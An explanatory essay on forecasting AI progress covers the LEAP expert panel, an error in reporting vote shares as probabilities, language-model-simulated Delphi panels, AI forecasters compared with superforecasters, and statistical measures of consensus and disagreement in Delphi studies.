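Yet LEAP's question has not resolved. Under its criteria, the Clay Institute must first credibly report that AI, or people who testify that AI helped them substantially, found a solution. If people were involved, a majority of five mathematicians from the relevant field must then agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and unlikely to have been possible without the AI. If Clay has made no credible report by the date in question, the answer is "No".

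Clay's president, Martin Bridson, called the Riemann proof an announcement of historic significance but said assessing it would take time. He has not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize, because the prize rules predate modern AI. LEAP's criteria require only a report of a solution, not an award, so Clay could satisfy them before deciding on the prize.

If the Forecasting Research Institute decided to wait for a Clay prize, it would have to wait until at least about the end of 2028, too late for the 2027 forecast. Clay's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, and no journal had published a full human-readable account of the Riemann proof by early December 2026. The gap for the Poincaré conjecture was more than seven years, and a similar gap now would also be too late for 2030.

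The vote of the five mathematicians looks easier to predict. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that, by Alpöge's own account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet expert in those parts of the argument, so it would be hard to claim that he could have produced them alone. But a rival proof, written entirely by people, appeared on the same day. If it holds up, a strict judge might say that mathematicians could have managed without AI.

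If Clay reported a solution in 2028 and the five mathematicians agreed, the median expert's forecasts would get these Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Resolution date | Forecast | Answer | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2027 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

The forecast for 2027 would look nearly perfect, even though the proof came more than a year before the deadline. Some panellists gave low chances because Clay's procedures are slow, and they would deserve that score. Others thought AI could not do the mathematics and would get the same score by luck.

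The early proof does not show that 60% was a bad forecast for 2040. An event with a 60% chance should happen more often than not, and when it does, the forecast gets a better Brier score than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%. One success is almost no evidence that the experts' 60% forecasts are too low. A researcher would need to check many of them. If 19 out of 20 unrelated ones came true, the experts would clearly have been too cautious.

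The date of the proof is more informative than the fact that the problem was solved. If one forecaster gave a 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, as the median expert did, and another gave 30%, the proof was three times as likely under the second forecast. Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should now think it 75% likely that the second has the better picture of AI in mathematics. That is a substantial change, but events that good forecasters give a 10% chance do sometimes happen.

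The panellists' written reasons can be judged more clearly than their numerical forecasts. Many panellists with low forecasts argued that language models could not produce the deep new ideas needed for a Millennium problem, or that the field would first need entirely new designs. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about these problems. Some panellists with high forecasts had predicted that ordinary improvements in the models, combined with tools such as Lean, would be enough. They were right about this, and a forecast for 2040 that still relies on the first group's reasoning needs revising whatever the Clay Institute decides.

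### Vote shares reported as probabilities

The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 drew the most criticism. In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel which of the three descriptions best matches what has happened. In 2025 it asked panellists to predict what percentage would choose each one. The averages of 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress are therefore predicted shares of a vote, but Murphy and colleagues at first reported them as the probabilities of the scenarios.

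Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A political analyst who expects a party to win 23% of the vote does not think it has a 23% chance of winning the election. The two figures can differ widely, and neither can be calculated from the other without more information.

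A panellist might think rapid progress is 23% likely, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't (numbers adapted from titotal's). The average share of votes for "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is the best answer under the institute's scoring, which penalises the square of the error. If the penalty were the size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. So this panellist could reasonably answer either 36% or 20%, despite thinking rapid progress is 23% likely.

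The calculation also works backwards, from an answer to a probability. A panellist who answered 23%, and who expected 90% of the panel to choose rapid progress if it happened and 20% if it didn't, would believe that rapid progress was only about 4% likely, because 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is roughly 23%. If the panellist trusted the panel to be unanimous and correct, the same answer would mean they thought rapid progress was 23% likely. Someone who expected the panel to vote at random might answer 33% for each scenario without having any view about AI.

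Probably few panellists did such sums. The question came with three and a half pages of text, mostly about the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread it. titotal points out that the researchers also confused three versions of the question. They asked for a share of votes, described the question in a footnote as asking for the probability that the panel would choose a scenario, and in the main text reported the result as the probability of the scenario itself. Some panellists who made the same mistake will have given the probability of the scenario itself, which the paper first claimed to report, but nobody can tell which panellists did this.

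After an exchange with titotal, the researchers corrected the passages in the paper and in their forum announcement. The paper now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the institute argued that the error did not much affect the report, because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. He is right about the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. For example, the median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, while Elon Musk had endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by then. But only a few of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and the scenario question was the one readers were most likely to quote.

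Bouchard made two further complaints in a comment under titotal's post. The first was that the paper had left out the words "best matching", which made a vote for the nearest of three descriptions look like a prediction that everything in it would come true. The second was that the "slow" scenario already included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, which forecasters on Metaculus did not expect until 2032. Panellists who expected less than that had no lower option. Placing an ambitious scenario at the bottom of the scale may also have led people to treat it as the minimum.

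The institute asked about votes because experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. It could then never score a direct question, but it could still count votes. titotal accepts this reasoning but would also ask the direct question. Panellists would first give their own probability for each scenario, then the chance that it will be the panel's most common choice, and then the share of the panel that would choose it if it happened. The institute could score the last two answers in 2030, and until then readers would have the panellists' own probabilities.

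## Language models as panellists

LEAP pays hundreds of people to answer questions every month, yet some of its forecasts were out of date within about a year. A few researchers are trying cheaper panels in which language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, replace the experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran a complete Delphi procedure this way in *Scalable Delphi*. Their questions were mostly about how much AI would help people carry out cyberattacks, so their results are only indirectly relevant to forecasts for 2040.

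### A Delphi study without people

The researchers first write descriptions of five experts. For the cyberattack questions, these were a specialist in defending networks, an engineer who takes malicious software apart, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The model then answers each question once in each role, using the same briefing each time and without access to the other answers. Each answer consists of a number, a plausible range and written reasons.

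Another copy of the model acts as mediator. It writes an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower figures, without recommending a figure. The model reads this summary in each role and confirms or revises its answer. The panel's estimate is the mean or median of the last round.

A three-round Delphi study with human panellists typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz repeated one in about 11 minutes, for $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, a researcher can rerun the study whenever the evidence changes. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet measurements made after 2018 to a study of sea-level rise and ran it again, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Nobody knows yet whether the lower estimates are more accurate.

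### Checks against test scores

Lorenz and Fritz began with numbers they could check, because nobody can look up the true chance that an attack on a hospital will succeed. They used three published tests of how often AI systems succeed at security tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the other results and descriptions of the systems.

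| Test | Correlation with true results (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the mean of the other results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The models had not simply memorised the results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores from memory, without providing any other scores, GPT-5.1 was off by 19 points on average and Opus by 13. When the researchers removed the names of the test and the AI systems, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so the estimates depended on prior information about which systems were better.

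However, the panels answered these questions in a single round, so the high correlations don't show whether the Delphi procedure helps. Most of the hidden results also fell between results the panel could see. On CyberGym, the estimates were least accurate when the hidden system had beaten all the others, and most forecasts of AI in 2040 likewise require predicting beyond past results. The ranges were too narrow as well, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

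### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat three studies of human experts. In one, Murray and colleagues had asked two panels how likely an attacker was to succeed in developing malicious software with help from AI systems of varying ability. GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 percentage points from the first panel's. But the two panels were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1's estimates must have been on average at least 11.6 points from the second panel's. How closely the model's estimates match experts' therefore depends on which experts the researchers recruited.

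The second study, by Barrett and colleagues, was about ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The models' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for counts. For example, the humans estimated that the number of attackers would rise from 10 to 30 if the most capable AI was available. The estimate from GPT-5.1's panel was 27, and the estimate from Opus's panel was 175.

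The third was the study of sea-level rise, with projections up to 2300. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres of rise from melting ice sheets, roughly half the human experts' median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that models match human experts best over short periods and close to known starting values, but the match was poor even for 2050.

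The wording of one ransomware question misled most of the model roles. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. The question was about the average among victims who pay, and the human experts understood it that way. In both models' panels, four of the five roles multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average across all victims. The fifth Opus role began at $575,000 but dropped to $275,000 after the mediator's summary because it was an outlier, much as group pressure can lead a human Delphi panellist to abandon a correct reading. In GPT-5.1's panel, the fifth role kept its answer and correctly explained why the others were lower.

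After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, every role's first estimate in both panels was within 6% of $550,000. This suggests a modest use for simulated panels: researchers can do a trial run for a few dollars to find ambiguous questions before sending them to people whose time is expensive.

### Fifty copies of one model

The main objection to simulated panels is that fifty copies of one model don't give fifty independent opinions. The copies all learned from the same data, so they are likely to make similar errors, and averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they differ. Asking the copies to answer as people with different jobs may change their vocabulary more than their judgement.

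Lorenz and Fritz's own figures support the objection. On the ransomware questions, first-round estimates from the same model in different roles differed by 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from different models in the same role differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator's summary, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. When the researchers replaced the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters, the panel's estimates changed by only two to three points.

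Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether models forecast better after reading one another's reasons. They used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament in spring 2025. The models worked in groups of three. Each model forecast a question alone, read the group's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others had three copies of one model. The members of a group received either the same background information or different pieces of it.

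The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.69.

| Group and information | Before sharing | After sharing | Change | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
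| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| One model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| One model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Sharing reasons helped the mixed groups slightly but did not help the copies. The gain of 0.020 is roughly equivalent to raising the probability on the right answer from 60.6% to 61.8%. This gain is less certain than the p-value of 0.017 alone would indicate, because the researchers ran four comparisons without adjusting the significance threshold. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by four gives 0.0125, and none of the results meets it.

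The mixed groups were ahead before they shared anything, by 0.024 with the same information and 0.042 with different information. Using different models therefore seems to have helped at least as much as letting them compare reasons. Schneider and Schramm had expected groups to gain by pooling facts, but the extra information didn't significantly improve even the first forecasts, so their experiment couldn't properly test that idea.

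Simulated experts can also vary less in their answers than real ones. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked six models to play six real cybersecurity professionals, matching each person's job, industry and experience. The models' answers agreed very little with those of the people they imitated. Across the whole study, the models' answers varied less than human answers and stayed closer to the middle of the scale.

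The researchers then asked the models to reproduce the results of a survey of 20 practitioners. Ten runs of the same model gave almost identical distributions, but for most models these differed considerably from the practitioners' distribution. More runs would have made these models' results look more precise without bringing them closer to the practitioners' answers. The models also failed to follow changes in a yearly industry survey between 2017 and 2025.

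These results probably understate how well current models would do, because the six tested included GPT-4 and two small versions of Llama. Some of the questions were about the respondents' own workplaces, which a model could not know about. Forecasts rely more on public information, so a model has a better chance of matching an expert on one. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using models to try out questionnaires and suggest hypotheses, but not to replace experts.

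A panel of models from different companies is better than copies of one model, but five such models probably amount to fewer than five independent forecasters. GPT-5.1 and Opus misread the ransom question in the same way and at the same rate, and both gave about half the human figure for sea level in 2050. Researchers should at least publish each model's first-round answer, so that readers see estimates of 27 and 175 attackers instead of an average of 101.

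### Models that summarise and experts who judge

*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) describes another option, which keeps human experts and has a language model summarise evidence from sources that a human facilitator has approved. About six senior experts then rate a list of statements and explain their ratings, and the facilitator compares their reasons. The model also rates the statements so that the researchers can see where it differs from the experts. Speed and Metwally developed the design at Google and tested it with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

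The researchers tested the design on medicine and sports training, not forecasting. In the first test, the model reproduced 95% of the conclusions in six published expert statements. It had been told to use only evidence available at the time, but that instruction cannot remove later publications from its training data, so the figure may overstate the model's ability. In the second test, the model and six clinicians leaned the same way on 19 of 20 questions about insomnia, but the model's reasons did not draw on practical experience as the clinicians' did.

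Two panels of six experts rated 302 statements about endurance and strength training, and reached consensus on more than 90% of them. The rate is high partly because Speed and Metwally count a "conditional consensus" when experts give different ratings for compatible reasons. For example, if one coach recommends a weekly rest day and another says that experienced runners can skip it, the facilitator may decide that they agree.

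This category could be useful in forecasting. If one panellist expects a milestone in 2034 provided advanced chips remain easy to buy, and another expects it in 2045 because of export controls, they may agree about the technology and differ only about trade policy. A median of their dates would hide this. But the method gives the facilitator considerable influence over how much agreement the study reports. Both training studies also had only one round, so the experts never responded to each other's reasons.

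### How accurate AI forecasters are in late 2026

AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports results from the institute's own test, which takes some questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

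Overall, the institute could not distinguish Cassi's accuracy from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), though this doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. The superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difference between old and new questions, and that adjustment becomes less reliable each year. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

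Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be settled from a database. It also suspects that the leading systems may partly be repeating market prices. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but the second point is important for long-range forecasting, because a system that does well by copying a market will have little to copy when someone asks about AI companions in 2040.

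Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, because its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots that summer by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more bots didn't make up for their lower quality.

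In September an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. It adds that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

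### Why skill over months may not carry over to 2040

All these contests cover short periods. The spring tournament's 297 questions, for example, concerned events between January and May 2026, according to Metaculus. Over a few months, a forecaster can do well by reading the latest news and assuming most things will stay roughly as they are. But small errors about the pace of change compound over 14 years. If a quantity grows by 40% a year and a forecaster expects 30%, the forecast is less than 2% too low after three months, but after 14 years the true figure is 2.8 times the forecast.

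Developers also improve AI forecasters by giving a model old data, asking it about events that have since happened, and seeing which changes to the system would have helped. They can't do this for long-range questions, because practising 15-year forecasts would require a capable model that knew nothing after about 2011. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI as the dream experiment for testing long-term forecasts.

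Language models are particularly weak at forecasting AI itself. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some researchers told him that this and similar misses could count as one large error, because AI abilities tend to advance together. Others thought that the usual method of starting from past rates and adjusting slightly may work badly for AI.

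Role-playing doesn't seem to solve this problem. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that when a model is asked to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress, it raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what those views imply. A simulated panel with an "optimist" and a "sceptic" would therefore give a wider range of answers, but not necessarily better reasons.

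Many questions about 2040 are also conditional, such as how many office jobs will remain if AI can do most office tasks. About a year earlier, the institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its staff expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasts that look years ahead, though good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. Researchers could start a test now by giving several companies' models the same questions as LEAP's panel and storing their answers and reasons. The questions that resolve in 2030 would allow a first comparison of people and models over more than a few months.

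## How agreement and disagreement are measured and charted

Panel members, whether people or language models, rarely all give the same answer, so researchers have to describe how far the panel agrees. In *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, von der Gracht (2012) identified 15 types of measure for consensus, stability or both. Two measures can give contradictory results for the same answers, so a claim that a panel "reached consensus" means little unless readers know which measure the researchers used.

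### Four measures on a small panel

Suppose ten panellists rate three statements about 2040 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

| Statement | Ratings, in order | Rated 4 or 5 | Median | Width of interquartile range | Coefficient of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most schools will use AI tutors | 3 4 4 4 4 4 4 5 5 5 | 90% | 4 | 1 | 14% |
| Software will replace most court interpreters | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 4 4 4 | 30% | 3 | 1 | 14% |
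| Most new code will go into use without a person reading it | 1 1 2 2 2 4 4 4 5 5 | 50% | 3 | 2 | 49% |

Percentage agreement is the share of panellists whose answers fall in a chosen part of the scale, here 4 or 5. With a threshold of 75%, the panel reaches consensus only on the tutors.

The interquartile range gives a different result. Many researchers count a range of 1 or less on a five-point scale as consensus, and by that rule the panel also agrees about the interpreters.

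The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The tutors' mean is 4.2. The squared distances of the ten answers from 4.2 add up to 3.6, so their average is 0.36 and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 4.2 gives 14%. Researchers who divide by nine instead of ten get 15%. *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*, a 2026 plan for a Delphi study on childhood tic disorders, accepts a coefficient of up to 25%, a limit the interpreters also meet.

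The measures give different results for the statement about interpreters because some track agreement with the statement and others track agreement among the panellists, a distinction made in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*. Most panellists are neutral on this statement, and their views hardly differ. A researcher could truthfully report either that 30% of the panel agreed with it or that the panel was close to unanimous.

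The coefficient of variation also depends on where the scale starts, which makes it unsuitable for dates. In the invented panel on Rome's driverless taxis, the standard deviation of the second-round answers is 12.1 years. Dividing that by the mean year, 2041, gives a coefficient of 0.6%, so almost any panel would pass a 25% limit. If the same answers are measured in years from 2026, the mean is about 15 and the coefficient is 81%.

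That panel also shows how the choice of measure affects apparent convergence. The interquartile range fell from twelve years to six between the rounds, but the standard deviation fell only from 12.5 to 12.1, because one panellist stayed at 2070. That forecast accounts for most of the standard deviation but has no effect on the interquartile range.

For rankings, researchers often use Kendall's W. Suppose three panellists rank four obstacles to using AI in hospitals, with 1 for the most serious.

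| Panellist | Regulation | Cost | Training | Public trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The formula is W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where m is the number of panellists, n is the number of items they rank, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the items' totals and the average total. Here the average total is 7.5 and the squared distances are 12.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 20.25, so S is 35. With m = 3 and n = 4, W = (12 × 35) / (9 × 60), or about 0.78. W would be 1 if all three panellists had given the same ranking, and 0 if every item had the same total.

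Researchers usually report a significance test alongside W, but the test only shows that the rankings are unlikely to be random. When 28 people rank 25 items, any W above about 0.05 is significant at the usual 5% level. A W of 0.05 means almost no agreement, but readers may take "significant agreement" to mean strong agreement.

A low W is also ambiguous, because the experts may have had no strong preferences or strong preferences that cancelled out. If half a panel ranks four items from first to last and the other half ranks them in reverse, W is 0. In the European study of AI policy, the average ranks of five aspects of governance all lay within 0.19 of 3, so W must have been below 0.02, and either explanation could account for that.

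### How much the thresholds vary

Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. The researchers in 98 of them said they were assessing consensus, but only 72 of the studies defined it. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of such reviews, reports that one review found thresholds for percentage agreement from 20% to 100%.

Practice in medicine has since become somewhat more uniform. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) examined 287 health studies from 2018 to 2021 and found that 81% defined consensus as percentage agreement. According to *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, a 2026 plan for a study of nursing staff, health researchers commonly set the threshold at 70%, 75% or 80%. These figures are conventions, and no experiment has shown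 that forecasts with 80% agreement come true more often than those with 70%.

Researchers should at least choose the threshold for consensus before they see the answers. If 72% of a panel agrees, a researcher who has not yet set the threshold can report consensus by picking 70% or deny it by picking 75%. In the reviews that *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* covers, the share of studies that defined consensus in advance ranged from 43% to 89%.

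The rule for counting answers can matter more than the threshold. The European policy study's rule is to add up any two neighbouring answers. Under that rule, the example panel reaches 100% agreement on the interpreters, because everybody chose 3 or 4. Agreement is only 30% when just 4 and 5 count. The length of the scale matters too. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of scales with three, five and nine points, all with a 75% threshold. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, but the researchers had also counted different numbers of points as agreement.

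One of the most common thresholds for consensus, an interquartile range of 1 or less, seems to come from a misreading. *Q sample construction*, a study of opinions about codeine dependence, found that several researchers had cited two earlier papers for this threshold, but those papers used the interquartile deviation, which is half the interquartile range. Their limit of 1 therefore allowed an interquartile range of up to 2, and neither paper reported using a five-point scale. On the five-point scale in the example, the original limit would count the statement about unread code as consensus, although half the panel thinks it likely and half thinks it unlikely.

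A threshold can also influence answers if panellists know about it. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. When agreement was lower, some participants seemed to answer deliberately against the majority. A statement that starts just above the threshold may therefore gain support in the next round only because the researchers reported its score.

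Panels whose members have similar backgrounds also reach consensus on more points than mixed panels, so a high rate of consensus may reflect who was recruited more than what is likely to happen.

### Stability and panels with two camps

Consensus is agreement among the answers within one round, and stability is how consistent the answers are from one round to the next. *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage*, a Delphi study of how hospitals sort urgent patients, measured both. The panel reached consensus on an item when 70% of the answers fell in the top two or the bottom two points of a five-point scale. An item was stable when 70% of the answers stayed on the same side as in the previous round. The researchers dropped an item from later rounds only when it met both conditions.

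Having both rules helps researchers interpret the result. If 80% of a panel agrees but half the members have just changed their minds, another round could easily reverse the outcome. If a panel splits evenly and everybody gives the same answer again, more rounds are probably pointless, and the researchers can report a lasting disagreement.

The totals alone don't show whether individual panellists changed their answers. Suppose five of ten panellists agree with a statement in both rounds. The panel is stable if eight people kept their answers and one switched in each direction, but not if eight people switched, four each way.

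Cohen's kappa separates these cases by comparing the share of people who repeated their answer with the share expected by chance. When each round is evenly split, 50% would be expected to repeat their answer by chance. If eight of the ten people repeat their answers, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If only two do, it is −0.6.

Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, used a weighted version of kappa, which treats a small change of rank as less serious than a large one. Twelve health students rated and ranked eight statements about teamwork in three rounds. The group ranked the same statement first in every round, but individual students' rankings of it were not stable at first. Kappa for that statement was 0.31 between the first two rounds, the lowest figure in the study, and later rose to 0.71.

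Holey and colleagues also show how missing panellists can make agreement appear to grow. Seven students agreed with one statement in each of three rounds, but the share who agreed was 58% in the first round, 70% in the second and 58% in the third. Two of the twelve students missed the second round, and both disagreed with the statement when they returned. If consensus had required 70% agreement, the researchers could have declared it after the second round.

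Some of the usual tests for stability are wrong. Von der Gracht found mistakes in researchers' statistical tests or in the assumptions behind them. Holey and colleagues give the example of the chi-squared test, which earlier researchers had recommended. It checks whether the pattern of answers depends on the round, but not whether each person repeated their answer, so both of the evenly split panels above would count as perfectly stable.

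The questionnaire's design may also make answers more stable. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which experts changed their answers less often when they could see their earlier ones, although this made no detectable difference to the final consensus.

The median can be misleading when a panel is stable but split into two camps. In the example, half the panel rates the statement about unread code 1 or 2, and the other half rates it 4 or 5. The median is 3, halfway between the two middle answers of 2 and 4, although nobody chose 3. The statement about interpreters also has a median of 3, but seven of the ten panelists chose that rating. A reader who sees only the medians would think the panel was equally neutral about both statements.

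When five people on a panel think a statement likely and five think it unlikely, sending them the median wrongly suggests that the group is neutral. It would be better for the researchers to tell them about the split and pass on each side's reasons.

Quartiles are more informative than a median alone, but they don't show whether a panel is split into two camps. For example, LEAP's forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 had a median of 60% and quartiles of 30% and 81%. Those figures could occur whether many experts answered close to 60% or hardly any did. A count of how many experts gave each answer would distinguish the two cases, and for a panel of a dozen people it fits on one line.

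### Dividing the variance

Ratings show whether panellists disagree, but not how unsure each of them is. Researchers can measure both separately when panellists give a range as well as a central forecast.

Suppose three experts forecast what percentage of office work AI will do in 2040. Their forecasts have means of 10, 20 and 60 and standard deviations of 5, 10 and 10. To combine the forecasts, a researcher can imagine picking one expert at random and drawing an outcome from that expert's forecast. The variance of the outcomes is the average of the three forecasts' variances plus the variance of their means.

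The three experts' variances (their squared standard deviations) are 25, 100 and 100. The average of these, 75, measures within-forecaster uncertainty. The experts' means average 30, and their squared distances from 30 are 400, 100 and 900. The average of these, 467, measures between-forecaster disagreement. The total variance is therefore 542, with disagreement accounting for 86% and uncertainty for 14%.

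Because variance squares each distance from the mean, one person can determine the result. Without the expert who said 60, the average variance is 62.5 and the variance of the means is 25, so disagreement falls to 29% of the total variance. On a small panel, researchers should report how this share changes when they leave out the most extreme forecaster.

Murphy and colleagues made this calculation for all the LEAP questions on which experts gave ranges. On average, 49% of the variance came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. If all the experts adopted one typical expert's forecast, about half the variance would remain.

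The balance between forecasters' own uncertainty and disagreement among them can change with the length of the forecast. When experts forecast how much US work generative AI would assist, the standard deviation of the combined forecast was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030. Forecasters' own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030, and disagreement accounted for the rest. Both parts grew, but the variance from disagreement grew about twentyfold and the variance from uncertainty about twelvefold.

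These figures depend on curves that the researchers fitted to each expert's 25%, 50% and 75% points, and that the experts never saw. The researchers used a beta distribution if the quantity had an upper limit and a gamma distribution if it didn't. Half of each expert's probability lies below the 25% point or above the 75% point, where the chosen distribution determines the curve's shape. Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable in these tails.

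The tails matter because large distances count most in a variance. If an expert's central forecast is 20 and the quartiles are about 13.3 and 26.7, a normal curve through those points has a variance of 100. A Laplace curve through the same points has heavier tails and a variance of about 189. If each variance in the three-expert example were larger by that factor, the share of disagreement would fall from 86% to 77%, even though the experts' answers were the same. When the split is nearly even, such as 49% to 51%, the choice of curve could therefore change which share is larger.

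The combined forecast is also not necessarily the most accurate. Murphy and colleagues point out that combining well-calibrated forecasts in this way gives a badly calibrated result. They use the method because it keeps all the disagreement, which a better forecast might remove.

### What economists disagree about

Experts may disagree about AI's economic effects because they expect different AI capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to affect the economy differently. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement was mainly about capabilities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested this by asking about capabilities and economic effects separately. From October 2025 to February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people in AI companies and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American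 public.

The participants estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios like LEAP's. They then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, overall and for each scenario. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2030 was 2.5% overall, 2.0% if progress was slow, 2.6% if it was moderate and 3.3% if it was rapid.

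The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios and divided the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Source of variance | Growth in 2030 | Labour force participation in 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
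| Disagreement between economists about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In forecasts of economic growth in 2030, disagreement about AI's effects was roughly 50 times as large as disagreement about its progress. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects.

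The economists disagreed about how likely rapid progress was. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But this had little effect on their growth forecasts because they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If two economists both expect a one-point increase, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 20%, their overall forecasts differ by 0.1 points.

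A comparison with LEAP supports this explanation. In February 2026 the median economist on LEAP's panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both.

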